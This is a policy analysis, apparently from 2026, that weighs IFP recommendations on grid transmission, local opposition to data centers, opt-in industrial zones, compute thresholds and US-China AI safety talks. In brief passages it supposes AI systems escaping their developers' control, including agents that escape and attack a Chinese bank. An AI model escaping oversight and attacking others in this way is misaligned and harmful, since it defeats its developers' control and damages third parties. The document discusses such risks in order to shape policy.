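**Siting and paying for transmission.** One state can block a transmission line that would benefit several others. Under BAAJA, a developer can go to FERC if a state has not decided on its project within a year. FERC could previously take up such projects only in specially designated corridors. Hayes (2026), in *America Needs Permitting Reform, Not a Federal Power Grab*, objects that federal officials could now overrule a state and make its residents pay for a line they don't want.

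IFP thinks whoever benefits from a transmission line should pay for it. BAAJA lists the benefits that count, but T&D World's *BAAJA to Change U.S. Energy Permitting, but Bottlenecks Remain* reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie considers the problem unsolved because regulators and grid operators still have to divide up the costs. That process has held up many lines. IFP also recommends borrowing from the FASTER and BIG WIRES Acts. It calls them pending, but an October list by ACEG (2026), which tracks transmission policy, shows that nobody had reintroduced either bill in this Congress.

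IFP proposes a Grid Infrastructure Fund to protect households. Data center developers would pay the cost of serving their facilities and contribute to an insurance pool, in case a utility builds a line for a data center that never opens. BAAJA more simply requires a utility to obtain financial guarantees before building for a new data center of 20 megawatts or more, and bars it from passing the extra costs to other customers. Utah Public Radio's *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Grid Strategies that data centers will pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under the old rules. Seven companies had accepted similar terms in March under the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, but Mondaq's *The New Political Economy Of Data Center Power* notes that the pledge had no means of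 enforcement.

**Public investment.** The government's Transmission Facilitation Program buys capacity on new lines in advance so that developers can raise money to build them. With $2.5 billion, it has supported nearly 1,000 miles of line. IFP wants Congress to expand it and to help American factories make more transformers, turbines and cables. A separate House bill to renew the program faces the same 3 January deadline as the other unfinished bills. BAAJA makes it easier to hang better cables on existing lines by exempting this work from environmental review. A 2024 study by the University of California, Berkeley, and the think tank GridLab found that widespread use of such cables on existing lines could quadruple the pace at which the grid adds capacity by 2035.

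Most of the extra power will arrive late. FERC has to write roughly seven new rules in a year and a half. Wood Mackenzie expects the law to shorten permitting by about seven months for the solar projects it helps, with larger gains after 2030. Transmission lines take ten years on average. Even if Congress had halved that time, a line proposed in early 2027 would not open until about 2032, nearly four years after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. If the companies' forecasts are right, Recommendation 20 would therefore do little for the American lead during the years that matter most. Better cables and flexible data centers could help sooner.

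### The backlash against data centers

IFP cites a Gallup poll in which a large majority of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area. Slade, Stockton and colleagues put the figure at 70% in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*. When IFP wrote, fourteen states were considering moratoria, New York had paused permits for new "hyperscale" (very large) data centers, and Texas had stopped approving new grid connections until it finished an audit. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a national moratorium, which has not become law.

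The November elections showed how widespread the opposition was. Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected a rule requiring public hearings before large projects. Other counts differ slightly because trackers included different measures. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported that more than three-quarters of voters in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard backed complete bans.

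Many of the measures restricted data centers without banning them, most often by capping a center's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts. For frontier training, such a cap has much the same effect as a ban, because a 4-gigawatt run would need 160 sites of that size. It restricts AI agents much less, because they can run in many separate buildings. OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Local caps could therefore obstruct large training runs but do little to stop a company from automating its research.

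Data centers were also an issue in races for higher office. Sherrod Brown won an Ohio Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", and Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a statewide moratorium, was elected governor of Texas. Slade and colleagues at the advocacy group More Perfect Union count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who supported a federal moratorium. These candidates also campaigned on other subjects, and in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, cautioned against interpreting the results too simply.

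It is unclear how much the opposition has slowed construction. Tom's Hardware reported that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. IFP says opponents blocked or delayed at least dozens of projects in the first quarter of 2026. Both could be true, since towns can also stop projects by refusing permits. So far, IFP's fear of a national shortage is based more on what new governors and members of Congress might do than on the capacity already lost.

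### Opt-in industrial zones

In recommendation 21, IFP proposes that Congress create special industrial zones in places that volunteer for them:

1. A community applies through a public process, and the state and affected local governments approve.
2. Federal agencies check the site's energy supply, security and environmental suitability, and choose which zones to create.
3. A developer signs an enforceable agreement with the community. It could promise direct payments, guaranteed property taxes, school funding, apprenticeships or computing power for a local university.
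4. The developer provides or buys enough new generation, pays for grid upgrades, and guarantees that other customers won't be left with the bill.
5. In return, the project gets faster federal permits.

Congress would also pay for independent advisers, so that a small town could negotiate with a large technology company on more equal terms.

This plan answers some of voters' complaints, including higher electricity bills and a lack of local control. Communities that don't want a data center wouldn't have to apply. But a town that badly needs money may accept a poor deal, and neighboring towns could suffer from noise or air pollution without being paid. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes the opposition as part of a longer fight against placing polluting industry in Black communities, and points to the protests over xAI's data center in Memphis. Approval by local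 officials may not satisfy people there. Congress could require a local referendum and include nearby communities in the agreement.

BAAJA covers the costs that data centers impose on the grid, but the zones would need a separate law. In one respect, BAAJA moves in the opposite direction from the zones. Aaron Weiss of the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, says it gives the administration two years to advance permits for data centers on federal land and makes local objections much less effective. Scripps News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill aimed at lowering electricity costs* reports that Republicans blocked an attempt by Senators Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden to ban data centers on public land. People who lose a fight over a nearby federal site may be less willing to trust an opt-in program.

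### Would more compute speed up dangerous research?

IFP replies that companies could move compute to safety work and to serving customers. But the government has not set any thresholds, and the guidelines in recommendation 6 would be voluntary.

Growth alone would therefore add to the research. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for development and 40 for customers, favoring development as the leading companies do. If its compute doubles and its priorities stay the same, development gets 120 units. The company would have to move half of that elsewhere to return to 60, but under IFP's plan it has no reason to move any until it crosses a threshold, so the extra compute could help it reach the threshold sooner.

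However, a moratorium on new data centers would be a poor substitute for a proper limit. A company in a race might respond to the resulting shortage by protecting its research and raising prices for customers, which would slow diffusion more than automation. Companies could also build abroad, where American auditors and courts have less reach. These are good reasons to prefer building in the United States, but they don't justify building without conditions.

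Congress could make the missing obligation a condition of fast permits in a zone. A developer would have to agree to move a set share of its compute if CAISI found that its research had crossed a threshold. The agreement would have to cover all of the company's data centers, since otherwise it could run the risky research elsewhere. IFP proposes enforceable agreements with host communities, so adding one with the federal government would be a modest step.

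BAAJA has made this harder by giving developers faster permits without requiring any such promise, so Congress has less to bargain with than it did in August. The zones could still offer local consent and an even quicker process, which companies may value after November's votes.

### The five criteria

Recommendations 20 and 21 do best on the second criterion, because more computing power would make existing AI cheaper and easier to use. They also satisfy the first criterion if it applies only to restrictions, since neither restricts AI research.

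Recommendation 20 has clear benefits even if automated research proves harmless. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that BAAJA will lower electricity prices by 3% to 5%, saving households about $50 to $78 a year by 2040. But the law also has substantial drawbacks, and people who value strong environmental review could reasonably regret it even if AI never became dangerous. More than 150 climate researchers urged the House to reject the bill, according to WOKV's *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*, and analysts disagree about whether it will raise or lower emissions. A solar trade group expects wind and solar to provide 37.4% of US electricity by 2035, compared with 19.6% under the old rules. Wood Mackenzie is much more cautious, expecting 11% more solar capacity by 2030.

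Recommendation 21 would cost the government little and could reduce local conflict. It meets the third criterion more easily than recommendation 20, provided communities really are free to refuse. But that criterion doesn't cover the main objection to more compute, which concerns what happens if the risk turns out to be large.

These proposals do worse on the fourth criterion. New power would be available to both careful and careless American companies, and the fastest builder would gain the most. A company that delayed a training run for safety, as Anthropic did in November, could fall further behind. Requiring all developers in the zones to accept the same obligations would help.

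Neither recommendation creates a new AI regulator, so both formally pass the fifth criterion. But federal officials would choose the zones and decide who gets faster permits, which would let an administration reward its allies. Congress could limit this by publishing the selection rules and letting rejected communities appeal.

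## Talks with China and cooperation among AI institutes

Recommendations 22 and 23 are meant to make an international agreement on automated AI research possible, in case countries ever want one. IFP asks the US government to prepare shared guidelines and verification methods through its AI talks with China and a network of national AI institutes. By December 2026 the United States and China had started a dialogue and promised a channel for AI incidents, but nothing they had published mentioned either subject IFP wanted them to discuss.

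### Paying a little now for a choice later

IFP says these recommendations are meant to create "option value". Governments could reach an agreement faster if automated research proved dangerous, and they could drop the idea if it didn't. The preparation would take mostly officials' time and some technical work.

A rough formula for the value of preparing is:

chance of needing an agreement × increase in the chance of getting one in time × benefit of the agreement

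Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agreement will be needed to prevent $1 trillion in damage, and early talks raise the chance of reaching it in time by five percentage points. With these invented numbers, the talks are worth $5 billion. If the chance of needing an agreement were only 1% and the talks added only one percentage point, they would still be worth $100 million, probably more than a few years of meetings would cost. But however great the danger, the talks are worth nothing if they don't make an agreement more likely, so their value depends mainly on what the officials discuss.

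IFP thinks the United States may need an agreement even if it stays well ahead. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, so Chinese companies will eventually face the same risks as American ones. An AI system that escapes its developer's control could also do damage in any country.

### What IFP wants from the talks

In recommendation 22, IFP proposes two subjects for the US-China dialogue. One is a common set of guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. The two countries could begin by agreeing on what counts as a dangerous level of automation, and then each country could run the same tests on its own models.

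The other subject is verification. IFP wants officials to discuss which tools each country would accept and who would use them. The countries might inspect each other or rely on a third party. Talking early could save money, because engineers would learn that China rejects a design before they spent years perfecting it.

Recommendation 23 is about the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. IFP wants them to align their guidelines and verification methods with one another and with non-members that have similar institutes, such as China. The members would then take the results to larger international groups.

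Other countries matter partly because American and Chinese companies both run AI chips abroad, but the network currently covers the countries where they do so poorly. Of the five countries that the November chip rule singled out for new license requirements, only Singapore is a member.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The idea of a US-China dialogue on AI predates IFP's recommendations. Presidents Xi and Biden agreed to an earlier one in November 2023, and officials held its first round in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that little else came of that effort.

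Xi and Trump agreed to resume government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before IFP published its report in August, Reuters had reported that the two governments planned to hold AI talks around Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to Asia Times (2026). IFP's report suggested an agenda for those talks.

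Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York just before that visit. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), Bessent said the United States had proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. At the end of the summit, both governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

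Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. This time the two sides gave quite different accounts.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | In writing; next exchange "by November" | In writing; next exchange "in November" |
| Incident channel (September) | In writing | In writing |
| General AI safety (November) | Trump told reporters the leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails" | The countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI "under human control" |
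| Military decisions (November) | Bessent said in an interview that humans must be involved | Not mentioned in Xinhua's summary |

The Chinese wording in the third row comes from Xinhua's summary of Xi's remarks, which Global Times reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). It records what Xi said the countries should do, which is weaker than a joint commitment. Trump gave no details of the guardrails. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

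In describing the military agreement, Bessent said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Only the first version would clearly cover a single drone choosing a target. The second, narrower reading seems more likely, because the Pentagon had announced a new command in September to expand its use of AI and drones.

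So far, the agreement is known only from Bessent's description of a conversation. His statement left it unclear whether the two sides had agreed on any written mechanism for carrying it out, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI*. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

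### Did IFP get what it asked for?

The governments have created the forum that recommendation 22 depends on, but they don't appear to have adopted the recommendation's agenda. Neither the September statements nor the public accounts of Shenzhen mention automated AI research, shared guidelines or verification. It also isn't clear whether officials held the dialogue round planned for November or the leaders' discussion replaced it.

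The Trump administration seems willing to discuss AI accidents and misuse with China, but not limits on development. Trump's public comments make progress on IFP's agenda look unlikely while he is president. After the September summit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. However, his Treasury secretary proposed a formal notification system that same week.

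The incident channel, which IFP didn't request, could be the most useful result. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might suspect the US government, and a quick message through it could keep them from retaliating. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that before the summit, officials had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as possible subjects.

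The White House text doesn't specify which agencies would run the channel or what would trigger its use. It also doesn't give a starting date or specify what information the governments would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes.

The channel also needs better incident reporting inside each country. No federal law required OpenAI to tell the government about July's break-in at Hugging Face, and the White House can't warn Beijing about incidents it doesn't know about. The reporting bills in recommendation 2 would therefore make the channel much more useful.

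### The Seoul commitments as a precedent

To show that shared guidelines are possible, IFP points out that American and Chinese companies both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. Each promised to:

- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025;
- define the level of risk it would consider intolerable;
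- not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

The companies have a mixed record of keeping their commitments. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI) was among them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without proper details of its safety tests. Google denied the accusation.

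It is much harder to tell whether companies have kept the third promise, because each one sets its own threshold and largely decides for itself whether it has crossed it. California law now requires the leading American companies to publish frameworks, so their continued publication is weak evidence that a voluntary promise would hold on its own.

Seoul is therefore good evidence that companies in both countries will sign a general statement, but weak evidence that they would follow common limits on automated research. Several of the most important Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, never signed. The Chinese government made no promise on the companies' behalf. IFP's plan would improve on Seoul if the two governments set the thresholds together and used the same tests.

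### The institutes and the Manchester Compact

The network of institutes does not appear to have started the work in recommendation 23. Technical staff at the member institutes could compare test methods even while their governments' political disputes remain unsettled.

Working with China's institute would be harder. IFP doesn't explain how CAISI, the American member, would do this, although part of CAISI's job is to look for security problems in Chinese models. The White House stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments, so it may not let CAISI share methods with China. CAISI's small budget also leaves little money for diplomacy.

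In July, China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, as Roytburg reported. China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI so that a few American companies don't dominate it. If the ten-member network wrote its guidelines first and then asked everyone else to adopt them, many of those countries might see them as a Western attempt to control the technology, so IFP's suggestion to involve China early is sensible.

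On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a broader agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, a concern very close to IFP's.

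The G20 has a clear advantage over the network because China is a member. But IFP wants experts to agree on technical practices before politicians take them to a larger group, and the Compact could easily reverse that order. Leaders who must satisfy both Washington and Beijing may settle for vague principles. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Britain could improve its chances by asking the institutes to draft definitions and tests before the G20 leaders meet.

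Prolonged negotiations could also delay AI rules that Britain could have adopted by itself. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

At the UN Security Council in September, Dario Amodei suggested starting smaller. He proposed that countries first agree on things they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's promises. This seems more realistic than starting with automated research, because such a ban wouldn't require any country to give up a commercial advantage. It would also give the institutes a concrete problem to practice on.

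### Do chip controls help or hurt the talks?

IFP wants the United States to tighten controls on chips while asking China to cooperate on safety. IFP argues that a longer American lead would give the United States more leverage. Critics expect the controls to destroy the trust that cooperation needs.

There is some good evidence that the United States has leverage over China. Looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September. The November rule took effect the day the leaders met in Shenzhen, yet China promised more cooperation on AI in its statement. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

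However, the United States has not yet used this leverage to get a promise about AI that would require China to give something up. Both countries can exchange views, open a hotline and praise human control without changing what their companies do. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that Trump told Fox News China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. If China expects to get the chips anyway, it has less reason to make concessions for them.

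Chinese sources offer some evidence for the critics, but it is not clear-cut. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with the November rule and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He Weiwen, a scholar at a Beijing think tank, told Global Times, a state newspaper, that Washington must take concrete steps to fix the problems it had created. Neither called for China to leave the AI talks. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times argue that further controls will only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. That would weaken American leverage over time, and Bessent's own remark that China has ordered few H200 chips suggests this may already be happening.

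Some Chinese experts support safety talks despite the rivalry. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center in Beijing, argues that AI-related instability in one country can quickly spread to others. Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow there, told AFP that discussing chip exports in separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere" for the AI dialogue.

Sun's advice conflicts with IFP's argument about leverage, because using chip controls as leverage means discussing them together with limits on AI. The best compromise is probably to keep the two subjects separate at first. Technical staff could work on definitions and verification without mentioning chips, and political leaders could raise chip controls later if they wanted a binding agreement.

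IFP's argument has a bigger problem in Washington than in Beijing. IFP assumes that a longer lead would make American leaders more willing to be careful. Trump, who puts the lead at a year or more, drew the opposite conclusion in September, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Bessent likewise said that the best defense against Chinese models is for American companies to stay at the frontier. The current administration treats the lead as a reason to keep going, though a future president might use it as IFP hopes.

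Whether chip controls would prevent a serious agreement is unknown, because neither side has proposed one.

### The five criteria

Recommendation 22 fits the first criterion well, since IFP wants the guidelines to cover dangerous automated research. It also meets the second, because the talks wouldn't slow the spread of existing AI. It easily meets the third because meetings are cheap and an incident channel would be useful even if AI research never became fully automated.

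The main risk is that discussing dangerous research could teach China how to do it or reveal what American intelligence can detect. Officials can limit this risk by starting with published research. They should also avoid presenting the talks as proof that the danger is under control.

Both recommendations are meant to satisfy the fourth criterion by letting careful countries hold back without falling behind. They will do so only if verification works. Until it does, a country that follows shared guidelines could fall behind one that only claims to.

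Neither recommendation creates a regulator, so both formally meet the fifth criterion. But guidelines from the institutes could become rules in many countries, and Roytburg observes that a few well-funded companies can manage extensive testing and verification most easily. The network should therefore consult smaller developers and makers of open models, including those in China, before it recommends its guidelines to others.
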